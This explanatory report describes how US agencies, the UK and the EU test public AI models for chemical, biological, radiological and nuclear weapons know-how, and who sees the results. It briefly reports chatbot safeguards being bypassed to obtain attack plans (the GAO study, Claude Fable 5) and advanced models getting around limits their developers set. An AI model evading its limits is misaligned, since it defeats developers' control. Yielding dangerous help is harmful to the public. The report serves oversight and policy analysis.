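# Government testing of public AI models for weapons know-how

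## What does it mean to test a public AI model for weapons know-how?

Several governments test artificial intelligence models to learn whether they would help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. Testers give a model questions and tasks and judge its answers. A public model is one that outsiders can use, either through a company's service, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, or by downloading and running it. Weapons know-how means knowledge or practical help that would bring a person closer to a CBRN weapon. The main US testers are the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons and nonproliferation, and a testing centre in the Commerce Department. In Britain, the AI Security Institute does the testing.

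### The help that testers look for

Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can give some help to a person trying to make a weapon. They can find and explain scattered information, put steps in order, and suggest why a procedure the user describes did not work. Much of the information is already on the internet. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, a novice with a model can find the relevant pieces and apply them to a particular situation faster than with a search engine alone.

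A model's ability to solve practical laboratory problems deserves separate attention, because such help used to require an experienced colleague. Scientists call this practical expertise tacit knowledge, and people normally gain it only by working in a laboratory. The Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions, is meant to measure it by asking what went wrong in a described experiment. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, report that the top-scoring model got 43.8%, while virologists answering within their own specialities got 22.1%. They also warn that such a score does not show that a model could complete an experiment from start to finish, and they want evaluators to measure finding information, planning, troubleshooting and physical work separately.

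### How the four weapon types differ

Nuclear weapons have their own legal category of secrecy, called Restricted Data. The definition from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, given in the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, covers all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) points out that information can be Restricted Data even if it did not come from the government. Physicists worked out the foundations of nuclear weapons openly in the decades before the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first bombs. A model trained only on public text might therefore still assemble an answer that the law treats as secret, and a tester without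 a security clearance could not reliably recognise it. Even with the knowledge, building a weapon requires nuclear material, and making that material has so far taken the industrial resources of a state.

A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Little of the science behind it is secret, since hospitals and industry use radioactive sources every day. The main obstacle is obtaining suitable material, which regulators control.

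Chemical and biological weapons draw on large published literatures that medicine, farming and industry also need. The remaining obstacles are equipment, regulated materials and skill, and experts disagree about how much protection these give. Chan and colleagues judge that limited hands-on skill still holds novices back, but they also discuss a recent analysis that argues people overstate this barrier. Experiments that would settle the matter are hard to run because studying real weapons work could break national security law or the treaties that ban these weapons. Most studies therefore use harmless stand-in tasks, such as making a pharmaceutical or growing low-risk bacteria.

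The public evidence is uneven as a result. Biology has had the most attention and chemistry less. Published company policies also give more detail on who might misuse a model for chemical or biological weapons than for nuclear or radiological ones.

### Open-weight and closed models

An AI model stores what it learns in training as billions of numbers called weights. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and people can use the model only through a service that the developer or a partner controls. The developer of an open-weight model posts the weights for download, so anyone with suitable computers can run the model, alter it and pass it on. Claude is closed. Meta's Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 are open-weight, and OpenAI has released both kinds.

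The difference determines what anyone can do about a bad test result. If testers find that a closed model gives dangerous help, its developer can tighten the filters, watch for suspicious use, cut off accounts or shut the service down. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's thesis from Tsinghua University, describes how a developer loses all of these options once the weights are released. Websites that host the files can take them down, but they cannot delete copies people have already made. Users can also undo the training that taught the model to refuse.

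Open-weight models are close enough to the best closed models that this is more than a minor worry. Zhang cites an estimate that they trail by six months to a year. The gap can be smaller on particular skills. When OpenAI tested its open-weight gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 on practical problems in risky areas of biology, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model. But open weights also let outside researchers, including government testers, examine a model without asking permission.

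### The model and the product

People usually use a product with a model inside it rather than the model alone. The European Union's AI Act makes the same distinction in a passage reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, under which a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become an AI system.

Some components make dangerous help harder to get. Developers can train a model to refuse, which makes the refusals part of the model, but the filters that check users' messages and the model's answers are part of the product. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public private partnership* describes one such filter, a program that runs on conversations with Claude and flags those that suggest work on a nuclear weapon.

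A product may also let its model search the web, run specialist software or control laboratory equipment. Chan and colleagues report that such additions can make a system more capable than the model alone. A test of one product therefore does not establish what another product with the same model can do. An open-weight model has no single product to test, because each user can build a different one.

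### What the model can do, what it will do, and what a person gains

Testers who talk about "dangerous" models may be asking different questions. A capability test measures what the model can do, ideally with refusals and filters removed. A safeguard test checks whether the version available to the public refuses or blocks dangerous requests. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the resources they already have, usually the internet. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that the term most often means any change in human capability or performance that comes from access to AI, for good or ill.

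A harmless example shows the difference between what a model can do, what its safeguards allow, and how much it helps people. Suppose a school handout tells pupils to dissolve alum, a common salt, in hot water and put the jar straight into the fridge. Every jar ends up with a crust of tiny grains instead of one large crystal. Testers show the handout to a model with its safeguards off, and it correctly explains that the solution cools too quickly, so it has the ability to find the fault. But the school gives pupils the model inside a homework app that blocks all questions about chemical procedures, so a pupil who asks gets a refusal. If the school removes the filter, pupils with the app get the right advice, but their classmates have the same advice in a textbook, and both groups grow equally good crystals. The model gives these pupils no added benefit, though it might help a pupil without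 a textbook a lot and might save a chemistry teacher two minutes.

A trial in a real laboratory had a similar result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that stand in for producing a virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use leading AI models, which the researchers had picked for their strong scores on biology tests and which ran without their safety filters. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group without it, a difference well within chance. The people with AI did tend to get further through the intermediate steps. Because only nine participants completed the core tasks, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The models it used are also now more than a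 year old.

The gain looks much larger on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The two results are compatible because a model can greatly improve someone's ability to answer questions correctly while barely improving their ability to grow cells in a dish.

### Before release, after release, and again

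Testing a model before release is the most useful time to find a problem, because the developer can still hold the model back, retrain it or add filters. For an open-weight model, it is also the only time a finding can keep the weights out of circulation. But early testers may work with a version of the model, or a set of filters, that differs from what the public later receives.

Testing after release avoids that weakness. In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal matters for the US Congress, posed as an ordinary user of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released that November, reports that each service produced feasible information for an attack in under 12 hours. The attacks involved explosives or the electrical grid, not any of the four weapon types, but the exercise is a clear example of a safeguard test. Each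 product's safeguards responded, but the investigators got past them. The information was not new, but the services produced a workable plan in hours, when GAO would have expected it to take weeks or months.

GAO's exercise was a single study, so it describes only the models available at the time. A standing programme has the money and staff to repeat its tests as models change. The US government set out to build one for nuclear risks in October 2024. According to Liang's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (2024), a presidential memorandum that month gave the NNSA 120 days to develop a capability for "rapid systematic testing" of AI models' capacity to create or worsen nuclear and radiological risks. The NNSA had already begun on a smaller scale. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) describes a pilot in which NNSA experts probed Claude 3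 Sonnet from April 2024 and then its successor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The pilot did repeat its tests as the models changed, but it was due to end in February 2025.

### Why governments test when developers already do

Developers have advantages as testers because they see a model first, can switch off its safeguards, and can act on what they find. In 2025, for example, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released models with extra safeguards after they saw early signs that the models might give meaningful help towards chemical or biological weapons, or could not rule it out.

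Companies most obviously lack secret knowledge. They cannot check a model's answers about nuclear weapons against information they are not allowed to see. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* shows how government can fill this gap. NNSA staff tested Claude models in a secure environment for a year, and the agency then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that separate worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it and build a filter from it.

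Expertise is scarce outside the secret fields as well. A 2024 report by the US Department of Homeland Security found that AI companies took varied approaches and had "inconsistent access" to specialists in chemical and biological threats. Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the office behind the report, said of the companies in an interview, "They're not quite sure exactly how to do that job" (FedScoop, *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*). The larger companies have built up their testing in the two years since, so this reason probably applies less to them now.

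The argument for independent testing has held up better. A developer that tests its own model is judging a product it wants to sell, and policymakers have limited information about how companies run such tests or how well their safeguards work. Some developers publish very little. Zhang found in April 2026 that twelve companies had published policies for managing severe risks from their models, and that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had largely stayed out of public discussion of who might misuse theirs. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, but a government can download and test it without the developer's cooperation.

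## Who does the testing, and who sees the results?

Several US agencies share the testing of public models, chiefly because one department holds the nuclear secrets and another deals with the AI companies. In October 2024, President Joe Biden set out which agencies should test for which risks. President Donald Trump withdrew those instructions in June 2026, and the public orders that replaced them do not mention CBRN weapons. The Commerce Department still tests for chemical and biological risks, but it is unclear from the public record whether the NNSA must still test for nuclear and radiological ones. Results go mostly to officials and to the company that made the model.

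### How the 2024 memorandum divided the work

Biden (2024), in *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, the directive known as NSM-25, gave each risk a lead agency. The division is in section 3.3:

| Risk | Lead | What Biden ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological | Energy Department, through the NNSA | Classified and unclassified tests |
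| Chemical and biological, unclassified | Commerce Department, through the US AI Safety Institute | Voluntary tests before and after release |
| Chemical and biological, classified | Energy, Homeland Security and Commerce jointly | A roadmap for future tests, and a pilot project at Energy |
| Hacking (for comparison) | Commerce for unclassified tests, the National Security Agency for classified ones | Voluntary tests at Commerce, a new testing capability at the agency |

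The US AI Safety Institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. The National Security Agency (NSA) is the intelligence service that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive computer systems.

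Commerce was to be the companies' main point of contact and to lead unclassified testing for the whole government. Its list of risks included chemical weapons and biosecurity but explicitly excluded nuclear risk, probably because of secrecy law, since a model's answers about weapon design may count as Restricted Data. The NNSA has the clearances and knowledge to judge such answers, so Biden told it to seek to develop the ability to test government, company-owned and open-weight models.

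The orders on chemical and biological weapons were weaker. Commerce could test models with unclassified questions, but Biden asked agencies only to prepare for classified tests. Energy, Homeland Security and the Institute had to write a roadmap setting out how many classified tests to run, on what scale and in what order. Homeland Security would supply information about threats and help interpret the results, and Energy would set up a pilot project with suitable experts and facilities. The roadmap also had to include safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for an attempt to develop weapons. That risk is real because treaties ban biological and chemical weapons outright and other countries watch for signs of cheating.

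The memorandum placed all of these duties on agencies and none on companies. The Institute was to test at least two leading models before their release, but only "subject to private sector cooperation". If a developer refused to hand over an unreleased closed model, the memorandum gave the agencies no way to compel access.

### Who was to read the findings

Biden made the President the main reader of the results. The Institute and the Energy Department each had to send a report at least once a year, through the national security adviser. The Institute had to summarise the tests it had run or received from others, and state whether any problem needed fixing and whether the fixes had worked. The Energy Department had to summarise every nuclear and radiological evaluation from the previous twelve months and recommend whether corrective action was needed. Both organisations also had to judge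 whether the testing methods were good enough.

Agencies had to share their results with the Institute, as far as classification allowed. The Institute would then tell the developer about any serious danger and recommend what to do. A single channel keeps departments from telling a company different things, but it could be awkward for nuclear findings. If the NNSA found that a model could explain something secret, the agency could tell the President everything, the Institute's cleared staff perhaps most of it, and the company's engineers only what they were cleared to hear. The NNSA's list of warning signs for Anthropic, written at a lower classification level, was one way around this problem.

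Section 3.3 did not require anyone to report test results to Congress or the public. Biden did order the Institute to publish guidance for developers on how to measure and manage these risks.

### The taskforce and the company agreements

A month after the memorandum, the Commerce Department set up a taskforce, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), to bring the agencies together. The Institute chaired it, and the other founding members were the Defense Department (including the NSA), Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health and the Energy Department. The Energy Department's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) lists ten of the department's national laboratories as participants, including Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three that design the country's nuclear weapons and their components. Members were to develop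 tests together and run joint red-teaming exercises, in which experts probe a model freely as an adversary might. The subjects included all four weapon types.

TRAINS gave Commerce's testers access to specialists they could not easily hire. It grew after the change of president, and more than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026, according to NIST's updated announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The announcement describes research, tests and risk assessments but contains no commitment to publish any of them.

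The taskforce also needed models to test. The Institute signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI later renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that the centre had by then run more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

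The companies also provide versions with weaker safeguards, which let testers properly measure what the models know about weapons. The new agreements allow tests in classified settings, where testers can check answers against secret information. An outside researcher would struggle to get either kind of access.

The agreements are voluntary, and the five companies do not include Meta or any Chinese developer. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the first two agreements made no provision for telling the public about tests. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) found on 11 May that the Commerce Department had removed the announcement of the three newer agreements from its website.

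### Does the NNSA still have to test?

On 5 June 2026, Trump replaced NSM-25 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which is mainly about getting AI to the military and intelligence services quickly. Section 3(f) withdraws NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The new memorandum does not mention the NNSA or nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological weapons.

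The Energy Secretary does have six tasks: to help plan computing facilities, help companies protect their models, apply AI to national security work, exchange data and models with other agencies, advise on a reserve of AI experts from outside government, and contribute to a strategy for securing AI systems. Helping companies protect their models is the closest to the old duty, because it may include joint red-teaming with them. But its stated purpose is to protect American technology, for example from rivals who copy a model by training their own on its answers, rather than to test whether a stranger could use the model to make a weapon.

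NSPM-11 also requires the Defense Department (the "Department of War" in the memorandum) and the intelligence agencies to produce standard methods for testing AI used in national security. Those tests are meant to establish whether the government can rely on a system it has chosen to use, so a model could pass all of them and still give a member of the public dangerous help.

Even so, the NNSA may be testing as before. NSPM-11 does not forbid it, and section 7 preserves any authority departments hold by law. The Energy Department's responsibility for Restricted Data comes from the Atomic Energy Act, so it did not lapse with Biden's memorandum. Trump also ordered a classified annex within 90 days (by early September 2026), and it could contain new instructions to the NNSA.

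The orders to test and to report to the President every year have ended, at least in public. The NNSA keeps its legal authority and its experts, but without a public instruction it is harder for Congress or anyone else to ask why the testing has slowed or stopped. The administration has not publicly objected to testing models for nuclear weapons know-how. Its stated objection to NSM-25, in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), was that it "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates", which is a complaint about how the government uses AI.

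The withdrawal also removed the presidential order behind the classified chemical and biological pilot. Commerce's unclassified work is more secure because it is part of the centre's current remit. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* commits the centre to lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks, "such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and to work with the Energy Department, among others. Nuclear risk is still missing from the list. It was also left out in 2024, because another agency had the task then.

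### The 2026 executive order is about hacking

Three days before NSPM-11, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a new government assessment of the most advanced models. The order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns "advanced cyber capabilities", meaning a model's skill at breaking into or defending computer systems. It did not replace NSM-25, although news reports often describe it simply as a system for testing frontier AI.

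The assessment begins with a classified benchmark, a fixed set of tests that officials score the same way for every model. The NSA's director uses it to decide whether a model is skilled enough to be a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and other officials. A developer may ask the government whether a model qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days (an earlier draft reportedly allowed 90) before releasing the model to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Those partners can then find and repair weaknesses in their own systems.

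Developers do not have to take part, and under section 3(c) the order cannot be read as authorizing a licensing scheme. The Congressional Research Service points out that a major developer may decline, the criteria may be too narrow, or 30 days may be too short to find a problem.

The criteria are narrow by design when it comes to weapons know-how. A model that gave excellent help with a biological weapon but had ordinary hacking skills would not be a covered frontier model. This could well happen with a specialised biology model, but it is less likely with the leading general models, because a system good enough at hacking to qualify will usually be strong in science too. The government could therefore use the same 30 days to run chemical, biological or nuclear tests on those models. The order leaves room for such tests by allowing coordination with other agencies "as appropriate", but it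 does not call for them or name the Energy Department.

*U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) attributes the administration's change of approach partly to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which proved highly skilled at finding software flaws, and to cases in which advanced models got around the limits their developers had set. The order therefore has the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency lead the work, and gives Commerce only a consulting role. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group the job CAISI was already doing.

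*NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in August that the NSA was playing a key role in the new programme, but that its deputy director would not name the participating companies.

Officials finished the voluntary framework that month, but the White House had still not published it when CBS News (2026) reported on it on 10 September. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project had sued for records under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. But according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the Office of the National Cyber Director then declined to produce key documents. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the final framework covers anything beyond hacking, and nothing in the published order suggests that it does.

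### What the public still gets to read

In June 2026 administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, also reportedly told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they put the executive order into effect. The centre would go on testing models and sharing the results inside government. This account comes from a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources, which Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises.

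The Associated Press reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that in August Congress had started asking why (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026).

That description is too broad. In July, after the reported pause, the centre published an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released on 16 June, a week after the Journal's report. The centre has also continued to issue guidance. NIST's December news list includes a draft on how to evaluate uplift, open for public comment until February 2027. The pause may apply mainly to American models, particularly those the centre sees before release, but this is a guess because the administration has not publicly explained the limits.

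If the guess is right, the public would learn about Chinese models that anyone can download and test, but hear little about the American models that the government has special access to. Other researchers could repeat only the tests of the Chinese models.

There are serious security reasons to keep some results secret. Restricted Data cannot lawfully appear in a public report. Published questions can end up in the next model's training data, and a high score may then mean only that the model has seen the answers. A detailed report could also show an attacker which model is most helpful and on which subjects it is most reliable. The danger is greatest with an open-weight model, because nobody can recall it after release. The reported pause came amid concern that Mythos and similar models might help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

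These reasons apply much more strongly to the test questions and the model's answers than to the conclusions. A government could state which model it tested, when, with which safeguards removed and roughly how worried it was, without printing anything an attacker could use. It could also describe how it scored the answers. Even a bare conclusion does some harm if it helps attackers choose a model, but the developer of a closed model could fix the problem before the report came out.

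Republican Senator Ted Budd made a similar argument to the White House at the end of June. In a letter published in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), he supported the NSA's role and asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued mainly that published findings help other researchers build better tests, and that CAISI's reports on weaknesses in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. Budd was writing mostly about competition with China and cybersecurity, but his point about better tests also applies to weapons know-how, because a flawed biology test is more likely to stay in use if only its designers can see it.

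### Who checks the testers

Secrecy makes it more important that someone other than the tester can check the work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the executive order because the NSA's director helps write the classified standard and then decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The paper proposes that research centres which work for the government under long-term contracts, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, should assess the models, while cleared agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings and do not depend on AI companies for money. Using them would take extra time, which matters when the whole review lasts at most 30 days.

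The proposal deals with hacking tests, but nuclear testing under NSM-25 had much the same weakness. The NNSA was to build the tests, run them, recommend what to do about the results and judge whether its own methods were adequate. It was also the agency best qualified to do this, and far fewer outsiders could have checked its work than could check a hacking test. Biden's requirement to send the findings to the White House provided some oversight, but officials there would rarely have the technical knowledge to dispute them.

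CAISSI has a different problem, its closeness to the White House. *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, October 2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited the same two men to help manage the centre. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

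Some critics fear that officials could tone down the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the President might bring the centre more influence and money, both of which it needs. It receives $10 million a year and has no permanent head. Its last director resigned after a few months, and the one before that lasted only days. The head of NIST is filling in.

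According to reports, Cairncross helped stop CAISI's public reports and now helps run the centre. The executive order also requires the NSA to consult him about which models to cover, and his office refused to release the framework documents. One small office therefore has influence over the testing, the threshold and the publication of the results, and outsiders have little to check its decisions against. None of this shows that anyone has altered a test result.

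### What the government can do after a bad result

Under NSM-25, after a bad result, the Institute would tell the developer what it had found and recommend a remedy, and the Energy Department would recommend corrective action to the President. For nuclear information, the recommendations could include steps to prevent the disclosure of Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act. The memorandum created no power to delay a release or withdraw a model, and Executive Order 14409 creates none either.

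A developer may still have good reasons to follow the advice. It may fear lawsuits and bad publicity, and the government is a large customer. CAISI has agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, evaluate AI systems before the government adopts them. NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Those policies concern the reliability of the systems the government buys and its control over them, so a model that could provide dangerous information about pathogens would not clearly breach them.

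The government has also acted forcefully without a licensing law. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the administration forced the company to disable its newest models. PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* reports that Amazon's chief executive had told White House officials that researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said the government had cited unspecified national security concerns. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) describes the order as a ban on foreigners using the model and calls it chaotic. The Congressional Research Service links the order to the model's hacking abilities.

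The episode is a poor guide to what would follow from a bad CBRN test. The warning came from another company, and the government did not publish a finding or a standard that the model had failed. It does show that officials can get a closed model withdrawn from public use within days if they press hard enough. They could not withdraw an open-weight model that people had already downloaded, and a Chinese developer might ignore even a request to stop distributing one.

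Several bills in Congress would go beyond advice. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a testing programme in the Energy Department. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to take part and hand over information on request, including a model's weights. A developer that released a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

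The main proposals of 2026 would put the regulator in the Commerce Department instead. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compares three of them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would all have the government evaluate models and let it block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would station government evaluators inside the companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. None of the three had become law by early December.

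The choice of department matters for nuclear and radiological testing. The Department of Energy has the classified information, cleared specialists and laboratories, while the Department of Commerce has the relationships with companies and most of the experience testing new models before release. A regulator in Commerce would still need the NNSA to judge whether a model's answer about a nuclear weapon was correct. Since June 2026, no public order has required the NNSA to help.

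The UK's AI Security Institute, part of a government department, has no legal right to demand a model or delay its release. Like CAISI, it relies on companies' cooperation, although its annual budget is about eight times larger. The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has by far the strongest formal powers of the three, at least over models on the European market. It enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under Articles 91 to 93, the Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

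## Why use a national laboratory?

National laboratories test AI models for nuclear weapons know-how mainly because they hold the secret information needed to judge whether the answers are correct. The Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories, and contractors run nearly all of them. In the department's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024), Jill Hruby, then head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), argued that the department is unique among federal agencies in how it merges science with national security. The argument is strongest for nuclear weapons and weaker for biology and chemistry, where much of the knowledge is public.

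### Marking an answer can require a secret

A model might explain the same step in a weapon's design twice, with only one number changed. A physicist at an AI company could probably rule out nonsense, but if both versions fit the published physics, the physicist may have no way to tell which would work, because the experiments that settled the question are still secret. The company might then release a model that gives correct design information, or restrict a model because of an answer that wouldn't work.

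The company cannot ask the government which version is correct, because the reply would give the secret away. Someone who says "right" or "wrong" to every guess at a safe's combination will eventually reveal the combination. The people who write the questions, mark the answers and read the detailed scores therefore all need security clearances and computers approved for secret work.

American weapons designers hold a Q clearance, which gives access to Restricted Data, according to *Born secret*. Outside companies can get permits to see some Restricted Data, but the Department of Energy's *10 CFR 725.6* excludes data on the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons. A company could hire a retired weapons designer, but that person could not lawfully put secrets into a test on the company's own computers.

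Companies can still test models on published nuclear science. A poor score would be reassuring, but a high score would show only that the model is good at physics, not whether it can work out what the government keeps secret.

### Can a model reveal secrets it never saw?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, doubts that testing would find much. In remarks quoted in the institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan*, she argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so a filter to stop Claude revealing nuclear secrets is pointless if the model never had access to them.

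Two cases from the 1970s suggest that public sources can be enough to reach secret information. Zhang and Henderson's *AI "Born Secret"?* describes how John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information, and the government then classified his work. Three years later the Energy Department sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb. Morland had written it from public material and interviews. The government conceded that the science was public but objected to concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". A judge temporarily blocked publication, but the government later dropped the case and the magazine printed the article.

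Language models are good at this kind of gathering and combining. Biden noted in the 2024 memorandum that AI systems had already drawn new insights from redacted documents, and told agencies to consider this when deciding what to declassify.

Khlaaf is right that training data limits what a model can do. A model cannot look up the result of an unpublished experiment, and a design on paper is still far from a weapon. Phillips himself concluded that the government should guard plutonium better. But only someone who knows a secret can tell whether a particular model has pieced it together, so Khlaaf's doubt is a good reason to have a laboratory check.

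Developers have a legal reason to care whether their models reveal Restricted Data. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is classified from the moment anyone creates it, even by accident. It is a crime to pass it on with intent to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use it to do so. Zhang and Henderson think a court could apply this rule to a model's answers. They add that a developer that had publicly warned of nuclear risks might struggle to deny that it had reason to believe its model could do harm.

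They also suggest that an open-weight model could itself be Restricted Data if users can extract Restricted Data from its weights. If a closed model's filters work, perhaps only its answers would be Restricted Data. On their reading, the Energy Secretary could subpoena a developer suspected of releasing such an open-weight model, a stronger power than anything in Biden's memorandum. They reason by analogy from the *Progressive* case, which does not bind other courts. If they are right, a laboratory that found Restricted Data in a popular open-weight model would find it hard to warn the public, because a warning would tell people what to look for in the copies they already had.

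### What Biden asked the NNSA to build

Biden's memorandum, which President Trump withdrew in June 2026, is still the most detailed public plan for a programme to test AI models for nuclear weapons know-how. It listed facilities, automated tests, a way for experts to question models, arrangements for bringing models in, and tests of altered models.

The facilities had to handle both classified and unclassified tests. Unclassified tests are cheaper, more people can work on them, and the developer can see the results. Classified tests let staff check answers against Restricted Data and against secret information about threats, such as what a hostile group already knows and where it is stuck. The threat information helps testers judge how much an answer matters, because correct advice is more worrying when it addresses the step holding a group back than when it covers a step every such group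 has mastered.

Building the facilities has taken time. The Technology Modernization Fund, which helps federal agencies replace old technology, states on its page *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure* that the NNSA's limited infrastructure "prevents rapid evaluation of models for nuclear security threats". The fund's investment began in December 2025, more than a year after the memorandum. The $28.4 million also covers wildfire monitoring and software for radiation emergencies, and the NNSA had committed only $7.8 million of it at the last published count.

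In June 2026 the NNSA opened a cloud computing system with Amazon Web Services, the first approved to process Secret Restricted Data across the whole agency (NNSA, 2026). It is meant for engineering, simulation and data analysis, and for the NNSA's part in the Genesis Mission, Trump's programme to speed up science with AI. The announcement does not mention testing public models, though such a system would be an obvious place to do it.

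Automated tests, which a computer scores, let a laboratory screen a new model quickly and compare it with older ones. Biden wanted the NNSA to update the tests regularly, because a test that every model passes cannot show which model is more capable.

The interface for expert red-teaming was meant to let weapons designers follow up on a promising but incomplete answer, which a fixed test cannot do. Few weapons designers are also programmers, so they need a simple way to talk to a model inside a secure facility and keep a record of the conversation.

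Nuclear weapons experts are scarce, and they have other work. The Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, the budget request for the year that began in October 2026, lists developing and keeping experts who can apply nuclear science to AI among its priorities. The NNSA branch responsible for this work also assesses foreign weapons, responds to radiation emergencies and traces seized nuclear material. Biden's memorandum told agencies to use faster security clearances to ease the government's shortage of AI specialists. That would help a laboratory bring in AI engineers, but it would not give them expertise in weapons design.

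The request would raise funding for Nuclear Threat Science, the NNSA's lead programme on how AI changes the threat from weapons of mass destruction, from $148 million to $200 million. The money would also pay for work other than AI, and Congress may not grant the full amount. But the request describes the AI evaluations in almost the same words as Biden's memorandum and covers both open-source and company-owned models. This is good evidence that the NNSA under Trump planned to continue the work, even though no public order now requires it.

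The same programme holds classified exchanges with Britain and France, which both have nuclear weapons. Their scientists are among the few outsiders who could check an American laboratory's judgement of a model's answer, but the request does not say whether the exchanges cover AI.

### Bringing the model to the secrets

Outsiders normally test a closed model by sending questions to the company's computers. A laboratory cannot do that with secret questions, so the company has to place a copy of the model in a secure facility. Biden's memorandum called for technical and legal tools to move government-owned, open-weight and company-owned models quickly and safely.

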